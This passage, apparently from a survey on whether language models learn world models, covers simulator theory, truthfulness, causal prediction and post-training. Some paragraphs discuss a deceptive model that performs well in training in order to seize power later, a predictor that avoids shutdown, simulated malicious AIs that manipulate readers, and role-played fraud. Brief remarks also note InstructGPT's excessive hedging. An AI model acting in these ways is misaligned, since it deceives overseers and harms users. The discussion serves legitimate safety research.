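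Ordinary writers often leave out intermediate steps, so web text already provides some compositional training. This makes it hard to predict from the artificial worlds how badly a model like GPT-3 would do. Leaving out steps is also not enough by itself to produce a correct model. The taxi texts listed turns but not the intersections between them, yet the taxi networks, unlike Detkov and Thomson's, never had to predict the current location.

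### Would larger networks do better, and do people?

Most of these experiments used small networks and narrow data, so the failures might disappear in larger models with broader training. In the reversal experiments, however, GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters all failed. Detkov and Thomson made their networks and worlds larger and trained for longer, and next-state training still scored below 1%. Both tests kept the narrow task, so they don't show whether broader training would help.

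Vafa and colleagues also tried the force problem on three large models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models must have processed many explanations of Newton's law. The models had to recognise for themselves that the numbers were forces, because the prompt did not identify them. All three had training beyond next-token prediction, and their developers have since released much stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of pretraining.

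Another reply is that people have patchwork models too. Someone may know two routes through a city well without realising that they cross. This comparison is largely untested, because none of these experiments gave people the same tests. Berglund and colleagues cite research showing that people find sequences harder to recall backwards, and note that most people recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse. But they know of no human effect as stark as GPT-3's complete failure to reverse a fact it had learned.

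## Is a trained predictor an answerer, an agent or a simulator?

A base model like GPT-3 can continue a physics lecture, a conspiracy theorist's blog or a quarrel between neighbours. The beliefs and aims expressed in its text change with the prompt, so it is hard to say whether the model has any of its own. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argued that AI safety researchers lacked a category for such a system. They had mostly written about oracles, which answer questions, and agents, which act to achieve goals. janus proposed a new category, the simulator, for any network trained to predict raw data.

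The proposal is based on what each kind of training optimises for. Supervised learning trains a model to give answers that match the labels, and reinforcement learning trains it to behave in ways that earn a reward. GPT-3 was trained to produce probabilities that matched its training text, whether or not that text was true or served anyone's goal.

### Oracles, agents and mimics

An oracle is an AI built to give true answers, whereas GPT-3 was trained to produce realistic text. If someone asks a base model what is causing their headaches, it has to predict what would follow that question on a web page. This could be a correct answer, a wrong one or a second question from the same person. janus points out that a model that had to be truthful would be bad at imitating celebrities on Twitter or writing fiction. In an anecdote janus quotes, a user told GPT-3 to simulate a very intelligent version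 of itself, and its first reply was the right answer.

An oracle also answers once, whereas a base model can add its output to the prompt and continue, which lets it work through a problem in many steps. The order of the steps matters. If the first line of a text states an answer, a good predictor will continue with arguments for that answer, even if it is wrong. For this reason, janus thought it better to prompt a model with the start of a careful investigation than with the title of an article announcing the result.

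GPT-3 might still be an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. Given the chance, such an agent would write repetitive sentences to make the next ones easier to predict, and it would try to avoid being switched off. janus sees no reason why GPT-3 would learn to do this, because during training the next token always came from the corpus, whatever the network had predicted. GPT-3's internal activity at one token could help it predict later tokens, as the research on pre-caching found, but its output could not change what those tokens were.

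Other kinds of self-supervised training do give a network this sort of control. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. janus describes one that drew anime characters with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and bad ones would have exposed the image as a fake. The first network's output determined what the second judged, so training could reward the first for avoiding difficult subjects.

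janus also rejects the idea that GPT-3 is a mimic. Engineers use the term "behaviour cloning" for training a machine to copy a skilled operator, usually one person. GPT-3's text came from a vast number of people who contradicted one another. Describing it as a large set of clones doesn't help much, because language lets people combine familiar things in new ways. There may be no web page on which a beekeeper explains tax law to her sister in a lift, but a good language model can continue that scene from what it has learned about beekeepers, taxes and sisters.

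### The rule and the characters

janus compares GPT to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the subject, although they governed every movement of the student's pen. In the same way, the trained network is a fixed rule that turns a text into a slightly longer text. Applying the rule over and over is the simulation, and the network is the simulator. The characters and processes that appear in the text are simulacra (singular: simulacrum).

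Suppose the prompt is "Mara would not sell the boat for less than £900, and Tom had sworn to pay no more than £600." If the text continues with "Mara said", a good predictor gives high probability to praise for the boat. If it continues with "Tom said", the same predictor gives high probability to complaints about the rotten hull. If 30% of stories with this opening end in a sale at Mara's price, the predictor's expected loss is lowest when it gives that ending a probability of 30%, so training does not push it towards either character's aim.

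janus calls the general claim the "prediction orthogonality thesis". It holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The name comes from an older thesis in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. There is no lower limit on the characters' skill, since a clever predictor can also predict a fool. Karvonen's chess networks fit this description, as they played worse after openings that looked like the work of weak players.

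The comparison with physics has limits, as janus acknowledges. The laws of physics contain no facts about Paris, so everything a student knows about Paris is in the student, whereas GPT-3's weights contain such facts and any character can draw on them. A page of text also gives far less information about a situation than a physicist would need. It "severely underdetermines" the real events that led to the next token, which janus lists as an unsolved problem for the theory. The network can only spread its probability over the possible causes.

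*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the consequence with the game of 20 questions. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, so several objects may still be possible when the guesser gives up. If the guesser then regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

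Shanahan and colleagues describe characters in the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters could have produced the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. The model therefore resembles a performer in improvised theatre more than an actor who has studied a part. Shanahan and colleagues are describing behaviour here, and do not claim that the network explicitly represents a list of possible characters.

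### Truth and realism

If GPT-3 learned to be realistic, it should repeat mistakes that people often make, and a better predictor might repeat them more. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

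Larger models were generally less truthful. In a family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest scored 17% lower than one 60 times smaller. The scoring favoured small models because it counted "No comment" and other empty answers as truthful, and small models gave more of them. But larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models could not evade the question.

Lin and colleagues wrote many of the questions to catch out GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. This lowered its score and raised the possibility that odd wording had confused it. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on these questions, so wording alone doesn't explain the original results.

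The prompt also affected truthfulness. The largest GPT-3 was truthful about 38% of the time with a standard question-and-answer prompt, 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and below 20% with a prompt that contained conspiracy theories. A human participant scored 94%. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes the effect of the prompts as evidence that a language model can represent an author's desire to tell the truth.

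Lin and colleagues report that the encouraging prompt had little effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. That share was 21% with the prompt, compared with 87% for the human. The prompt seems mostly to have produced a more cautious character, who avoided false statements by saying less.

The training objective does not justify every false answer either. The standard prompt consisted of trivia questions with their answers, which suggests an author who checks facts. An ideal predictor might have expected that author to know the facts about mirrors too.

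Lin and colleagues predicted that making models larger would help less than fine-tuning them to do something other than imitate web text. They later added results for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. These systems scored higher, but still far below the human participant. Developers now give nearly all chatbots this kind of further training, so chatbots' scores no longer measure prediction alone.

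Falsehoods can also have other causes. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what happens when a user generates an answer several times. If the model is making something up, the answers vary widely. If its weights contain outdated information, the answers stay much the same. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might keep naming France as world champions, as an honest person would have done in 2018.

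A model playing a liar may also be consistent, but a liar has to tell different people different things. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays each buyer in turn can expose the deception by comparing the dealer's answers.

### Chameleon, role-player or model of agents

The philosopher David Chalmers had described GPT-3 in similar terms in 2020, in his contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. He thought it did not look much like an agent. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them, and suggested that perhaps we should ask questions about agency and consciousness of the systems it drives.

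Gwern put more emphasis on agency. According to janus, Gwern thought that long experience with GPT leads people to see an agent whose only interest is playing roles. janus objected that this adds a player behind the roles without evidence that one exists. The difference matters in practice because a player who cared about playing roles might try to keep the game going, whereas a simulator would produce such attempts only when a character in the text had a reason to make them. After talking to Gwern, janus concluded that Gwern's view was subtler and implied that, to model the world, a network may have to learn the same kind of optimisation that agents use.

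Andreas makes a narrower, testable claim. He argues that a language model sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote a text, and that these inferences affect the text it generates. His simplest demonstration is an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and isn't labelled with the author's type.

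Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. The encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent, but about two-thirds of the articles the network generated were consistent with an author of type A or B, as in the training data. After five statements, a linear probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for type A, it produced type A's statements 89% of the time. The network could therefore write as an author with either set of beliefs without holding either set itself.

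Larger models show some evidence of this. Andreas describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers edited a language model's representation of a beaker so that it represented the beaker as empty. Afterwards, the model never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. In one of his own examples, Lou leaves a lunchbox in the office freezer and Syd eats the lunch. Given the prompt "To prevent Lou from noticing", a version of GPT-3 generated a continuation in which Syd replaced the food with some from the vending machine. This plan depends on what Syd wants and what Lou will believe.

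The same model also wrote about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died but whose mother always made it for them in childhood, two claims that no sane author would believe together. Andreas concludes that the models he reviewed captured only narrow parts of a person's beliefs and goals. The version of GPT-3 in his examples had also been trained beyond next-token prediction.

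Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator itself has no beliefs, goals or agency, but they warn against taking too much comfort from this. If a model can send emails or use a bank account, a fraud it commits while playing a role still costs the victim money. Science fiction contains many AIs that turn on people to save themselves, so a model may play that part.

### Does the network simulate anything inside?

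Critics of janus's essay object that "simulation" suggests the wrong mechanism. A program that simulates a process usually follows it forward in time, but text often presents events out of order. In Yudkowsky's example, the text gives a product and then its factors. The writer started from the factors, so a network that only imitated the writer's steps would fail to predict them from the product.

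Defenders reply that the essay makes almost no claim about the inside of the network. In their reading, the text moves forward in time, and the network only supplies the rule for each step. One of them compares GPT to GraphCast, a neural network from DeepMind that forecasts weather. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates the physics of each one. GraphCast learned from past weather how conditions tend to change, and it forecasts without doing those calculations.

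This answers the objection but weakens the theory. Any program that updates a state step by step might count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which looks ahead through possible moves. Defenders reply that training on prediction produces a different kind of flexibility. A network trained to predict chess games could at least try to take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves and continue in his style, which AlphaZero can't do because its training rewards winning. The theory is therefore most useful for predicting how a base model's behaviour will depend on its prompt, and much less useful for explaining how the model calculates an answer.

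### What counts as a good prediction on new text?

janus's argument also assumes that the network learned to do what the training rewarded. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list several things that a language model might be instead. It could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or an agent that tries to minimise its loss. It could even be a deceptive agent that predicts well during training only because this helps it gain power later. These systems might have the same training loss and behave very differently afterwards.

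For some prompts it isn't even clear what the training rewards. Consider a news article dated 2030. Researchers have proposed at least three versions of GPT-3's "base objective", meaning the goal that its training optimised:

| Proposed objective | What it implies for the 2030 article |
|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Nothing definite, because no real article supplies the answer |
| Predict it as if the text were typical web text from 2019 | Continue as a writer in 2019 would who was imagining 2030 |
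| Predict it as if the text were a random sample from the training set | Nothing, because the training set contains no such article |

The last version describes the training most exactly. But if we accept it, we can't say that GPT-3 predicts badly on any text outside its training set, so we can't say it learned the wrong goal. The problem is smaller for an ordinary new web page, since we can treat the training set as a sample of such pages. For unusual prompts, the training data don't determine what a correct prediction would be.

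Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training data to a camera. A security camera turns events in a room into pictures, and OpenAI's collection of web pages turned events in the world into tokens. A predictor has to learn how both the world and the collection process work. Two networks could do equally well on the training text even though they had learned to predict different things. One might predict whatever appears on certain websites, including in future years, while the other might predict only what appeared before a certain date.

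To see which of these GPT-3.5 resembled, they asked one version of it whether excerpts from news articles were authentic, changing only the dates. It often called an article fake when the date was after 2022, but it sometimes judged the same article fake if dated 2050 and authentic if dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. They tentatively concluded that current models treat text from the future as fiction.

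They nevertheless expect prediction to be an unusually safe goal to train for, because it is simple. Once a network models the world, the goal of predicting it takes little more to specify, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences takes much more. A deceptive agent would therefore have less of an advantage in simplicity. This is a theoretical argument about which networks training tends to find, and it is weaker because the prediction goal must also specify the camera.

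Even a network that only predicts may need to plan. To predict a chess champion's next move, it has to find strong moves, and looking ahead is one way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues add that no predictor can model the whole world in detail, so they think any competent one will do some optimisation to allocate its limited computation. Searching for the champion's move is different from choosing words for their effect on the reader, and GPT-3's training favoured only the first. But because prediction may require this kind of search, a network may still develop some machinery for pursuing goals even if its outputs had no consequences during training.

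### Asking a predictor for research

Safety researchers hoped to use such a system without building a powerful agent. Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as a condition, so the model has to predict what would come next in a world where that text exists. They propose prompts that lead the model to predict people doing useful work, such as research on AI safety. They argue that the model has to simulate more than a text's author, because what people write depends on their surroundings and on other people.

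A prompt can specify only what a text looks like, not whether it is true. Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). It generated text stating that there was no single solution, which is probably how a real article with that title would continue. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is a research organisation), it generated text stating that the report presented a full solution. The added words made a confident report more likely, but did not make its contents correct.

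A greater danger is that the model may predict the work of another AI. A brilliant game of chess from 1990 was almost certainly played by people, while one from 2022 is more likely to have been played by a computer. The same may become true of research. If AI systems write 1% of the articles in a field, but each of their articles is 100 times as likely to be outstanding as one by a person, then an outstanding article has about a 50% chance of being by an AI. If they write 10% of the articles, the chance is about 92%.

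If the model infers that a dangerous AI wrote the text, it may predict something designed to manipulate the reader. This matters even if the model isn't very capable, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a malicious AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that asking the model for research from the future is safe mainly if that future contains no dangerous AI, in which case the research is less needed. Asking for the same research in the present may not help, because a sudden breakthrough is so unlikely that a hidden AI might be the best explanation for it.

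Researchers also disagree about how much safety follows from calling a model a simulator. Under the prediction orthogonality thesis, a character can be as skilled as the model's power allows, even if no human is that skilled. The thesis therefore doesn't support the conclusions some readers drew from janus's essay, that language models could never exceed human ability or that larger ones would only be more faithful copies of people.

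In the newest version of the idea, *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply it to chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic, where they work, is confident that this explains an important part of how its assistants behave. It is less sure whether later training also gives the network its own goals, and whether the description will still fit as that training becomes longer and more intensive.

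## Can a text predictor foresee the results of actions?

A base model can write a convincing story in which a patient takes a drug and recovers, but someone deciding whether to take the drug needs to know what it would do to them. An action-conditioned world model can be used to answer that kind of question, because it predicts the next state from a state and an action. GPT-3 took no actions during its training and learned instead from records of what people had done.

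### Seeing and doing

Suppose 1,000 people write forum posts about an illness. Half have a mild case and half a severe one, but they don't mention which. People with severe cases are more likely to take a certain drug.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered in a week | Did not take it | Of these, recovered in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
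| All cases | 500 | 295 (59%) | 500 | 400 (80%) |

The drug helps in both groups. If all 1,000 people took it, 725 would recover, compared with 650 if nobody did. But the best predictor of these posts predicts recovery with 59% probability after "I took the drug" and 80% after "I didn't take the drug". Both probabilities are correct for these posts, and more posts of the same kind would not change them.

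Severity is a confounder, something that affects both the action and the result. Taking the drug is evidence of a severe case, but giving someone the drug doesn't make their case severe. In symbols, where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside,

p(recovery | drug) = Σ p(recovery | drug, severity) × p(severity | drug)

p(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ p(recovery | drug, severity) × p(severity)

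Only the last factor differs. Severe cases make up 80% of the people who chose the drug but only 50% of everyone.

A text predictor can avoid this mistake if the writers mention how ill they are, because it can then learn a separate recovery rate for each group. The web also contains reports of trials in which researchers assigned a drug at random. A model might therefore continue a medical article with the correct statement that the drug works, but still predict worse outcomes in forum posts for people who take it.

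### What LeCun, Li and Sutton object to

Three well-known researchers argue that language models lack this kind of world model. All three have long experience of the subject, but they also have a commercial interest in the argument because they have founded companies to develop alternatives.

Yann LeCun used "world model" in this action-conditioned sense in an April 2026 lecture (Brown University, 2026). His slides (LeCun, 2026) contrast two kinds of agent. The first goes directly from a state to an action and has no way to imagine the action's effect. LeCun thinks agents based on language models work this way. The second uses a world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and searches for a sequence that accomplishes the task.

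LeCun also objects to predicting raw data. A network that predicts every pixel of a street scene must try to predict how each leaf moves, which hardly matters to a driver. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the internal vector for the next observation instead of the observation itself. This lets the network discard unnecessary detail, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, could move objects it had not encountered before.

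A network that is free to discard detail could turn every observation into the same vector, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Its predictions would then be perfect but useless, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this. Next-token prediction avoids the problem because its targets are fixed.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in *From Words to Worlds* (2025). She argues that language is a one-dimensional sequence, whereas objects in a world have shapes and positions and obey physical laws. Her definition requires a world model to generate consistent spaces, accept many kinds of input and produce the next state when given an action.

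In November 2025, Li also criticised models trained on images and video, reporting that even the best rarely beat chance at estimating distances and sizes. She thought this was partly because they convert everything into one- or two-dimensional sequences of tokens, which makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a short video. By October 2026, Zhu could cite early experiments in which researchers used GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots.

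Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, because they learn by mimicking people, who have models of the world. Patel replied that you can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised by a different response or change because of it.

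Sutton's first claim is too strong for a base model. In a conversation transcript, a question comes before its reply, so training tests the network's predictions of how people respond and adjusts the weights when those predictions are wrong. His point about surprise is fairer, because a model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it. The model can still use new information in its prompt, as Patel pointed out, but only within that context.

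Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, explains why Sutton considers fixed weights a serious limit. He and Javed, his former student, hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must rely on approximations and keep revising them for the part of the world it is in. They accept that agents can learn from simulators, but want each agent to build its own from experience so it can correct the simulator when a prediction fails.

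### Actions and results in the same text

The main reply to these critics is that text records many actions together with their results, as in recipes, repair guides, laboratory reports, chess games and logs of computer commands.

Zhu shows how next-token prediction can learn from such records. Take the text "The door is locked. You turn the key. The door opens." The second sentence is an action and the third is its result. The loss on these two sentences is

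−log p(action, result | history) = −log p(action | history) − log p(result | history, action)

The same network learns a policy (a rule for choosing what to do) from the loss on the action and a model of the dynamics from the loss on the result, with no change to the training objective. The dynamics model is a world model in the action-conditioned sense.

Now reverse the order: "The door is locked. Then it opens, because you have turned the key." The loss becomes

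−log p(result | history) − log p(action | history, result)

When a text about a locked door gives the result before the action, the network has to predict the result without being told the action, so it averages over what people tend to do at locked doors. It then has to infer the action from the result. Zhu calls this inverse dynamics, and it is useful for working out how to bring about a result you want. LeCun's description of language models as going directly from states to actions therefore covers only part of what they are trained to predict.

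Confounding limits what the network can learn from either order. It learns an action's true effect only if the text includes everything that influenced both the action and its result. The log of a text-based game roughly meets this condition, because the player usually knows only what is on the screen. The forum posts don't meet it, because their writers know more about how ill they feel than they write down. Zhu cautions that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long sequences of actions.

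### Language models as simulators

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators of text environments. Given an agent's past actions and their results, plus a new action, each model had to predict the environment's response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

| Correct predictions | Household tasks | Science laboratory | Text adventure | Online shopping |
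|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on interactions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

The first two rows suggest that Claude had already learned a good deal about how actions change a household, although its training went beyond pretraining. The examples may have helped partly by showing the expected wording. The text-adventure scores understate the models' ability to predict outcomes, because the same state can be described in many ways.

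The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller base model, on tens of thousands of GPT-4o's recorded attempts at the tasks. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, also scored above 99% on household tasks after this training. Both had an advantage in the household and laboratory environments, where they received a full description of the starting state. In the shop, they had to predict which products a search would return, which depends on the shop's catalogue and can't be worked out from cause and effect alone.

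Small errors could still add up over a whole task, so the researchers had agents carry out tasks in the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. For household tasks, GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded 57.4% of the time, almost the same as the 58.0% it achieved working directly in the real environment. For shopping, the figures were 16.5% and 29.4%, but starting the simulation from real search results closed nearly all of this gap.

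The simulators' performance also depended on which agents' actions they were trained on. When a laboratory simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's attempts, the weaker GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded only about half as often as its actions in the real environment. Training on data from four different agents raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Records of competent behaviour, like the shortest routes used to train the taxi networks, contain little information about what happens after a mistake.

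### Does learning to predict improve an agent's choices?

If prediction helps an agent plan, training it to predict the results of actions should make it more successful. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a language model when its prediction is close to what happens. This raised its accuracy on household tasks from 16.8% to 76.2%.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, examined whether such training helps because it makes predictions more accurate. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was rewarded for predicting the true next observation, the second for matching a real observation from a different moment (an incorrect target), and the third at random. The table shows their results on household tasks when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

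| Training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction but tripled its success rate, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than knowledge of the environment. All three trained copies spent far less time repeating the same steps and produced fewer invalid actions. Without the list of permitted actions, the copy trained on true observations succeeded on only 9.0% of single attempts, compared with more than 14% for each of the others.

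This is a serious problem for studies that attribute any improvement in an agent after such training to better prediction. Predictions can still help an agent that consults them, however. In the shopping environment of *From Word to World*, agents could use the simulator to check whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%.

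In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the properties of each molecule it designed before the molecule was tested. The best molecules scored 4.39 on average, compared with 4.21 for the strongest rival method. But the reported uncertainties overlap, and the system combined prediction with several other techniques.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, however it was built, must contain a predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps.

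The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent can fully observe the state and reach any state from any other. It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

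The proof recovers the agent's world model from its choices between goals. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door 50 times, and it can choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. Its first action, such as pressing one of two buttons, commits it to a goal. A capable robot chooses "more than" if k is 20 and "at most" if k is 45. It switches at around 35, which is 70% of 50. Its choices therefore reveal the probability, even if nothing in its design looks like a world model.

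If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push involves two sub-goals, making the push and getting the required result, and the button adds one more, so n is 101. The error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. Longer goals reduce the error further.

Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know the probability of success. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover these probabilities from the agent's choices.

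*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part. The extended theorem also requires agents to succeed at far fewer goals.

None of this shows that pretraining alone produces such a model. The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at long goals, and a low loss on web text is not evidence of that success. A base model may count as an agent in this sense if its prompt contains a goal, but we would then have to measure how often it achieves such goals. The Manhattan networks, for example, could reach almost any destination, but reaching one is a single sub-goal (n = 1), and in that case the theorem guarantees nothing about the map.

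The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, and the model it guarantees may lack some causal knowledge. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. An agent can achieve every goal that involves them without knowing which one triggers the other, unless someone cuts the wire between them.

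## What changes when a predictor is trained further on chosen answers and rewards?

In 2020, Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure self-supervised prediction would run into limits, partly because a useful system, such as a virtual assistant, may need to act towards a goal as well as predict. They suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, or adding other kinds of data such as images. Developers have since done all three. Researchers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

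### One question at each stage

Given the question "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?", a base model may continue with another question, as in a worksheet.

The first stage of post-training is usually fine-tuning on chosen answers, also called instruction tuning. Someone writes a good answer, such as "Twelve pens make four sets of three, so they cost £8." Training uses the pretraining loss but counts only the answer's tokens:

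L(answer) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. This is supervised learning in which the labelled target is a whole text.

Preference learning uses comparisons between answers that the model itself has written. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which Brown and colleagues cited, people picked the best of four. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts people's choices:

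p(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model scores the explained answer 2 and a bare "£8" 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers the explained answer is 73%. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier model limits how much the language model can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

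For some tasks, a program can check the result, so no reward model is necessary. Here the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is £8 and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the other options. Someone still has to supply the right answer or the test, but not the reasoning. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

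advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts reach £8, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token in the wrong attempts less likely and every token in the right ones more likely, even if a right attempt contains two errors that cancel out.

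| Stage | Text used in training | What becomes more likely after the pens question |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages | Whatever follows such questions on the web, including more questions |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | An answer someone wrote | That answer, token by token |
| Preference learning | The model's own answers | Answers like those people preferred, such as a clear explanation |
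| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | The model's own answers | Any answer that ends in £8 |

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust the model in much the same way but for different reasons. Pretraining makes a token more likely because it came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning does so because the attempt that contained it earned a high reward. During reinforcement learning, the model also trains on text that contains its own mistakes, which never happens under teacher forcing.

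### InstructGPT

OpenAI reintroduced labelled targets to the GPT-3 family with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers.

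The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. These results show how badly an unprompted base model suits people who want instructions followed, but not that the small model had as much knowledge as the large one. The additional training of the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6% of what GPT-3's pretraining had used.

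Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story-writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, so it must have relied on French learned in pretraining.

The kind of label mattered more than the number of labels. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of existing labelled datasets with instructions added. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to this model's 78% of the time. Such datasets mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

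InstructGPT made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%) in tasks such as summarising a given text. But reinforcement learning lowered its scores on some reading and translation tests. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing in next-token training on pretraining data. InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets, while InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

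### Does post-training add abilities or select among them?

InstructGPT's French story suggests that post-training mostly selects among abilities the model already has. Reinforcement learning on outcomes is harder to explain this way, because it greatly improves results in mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

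The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

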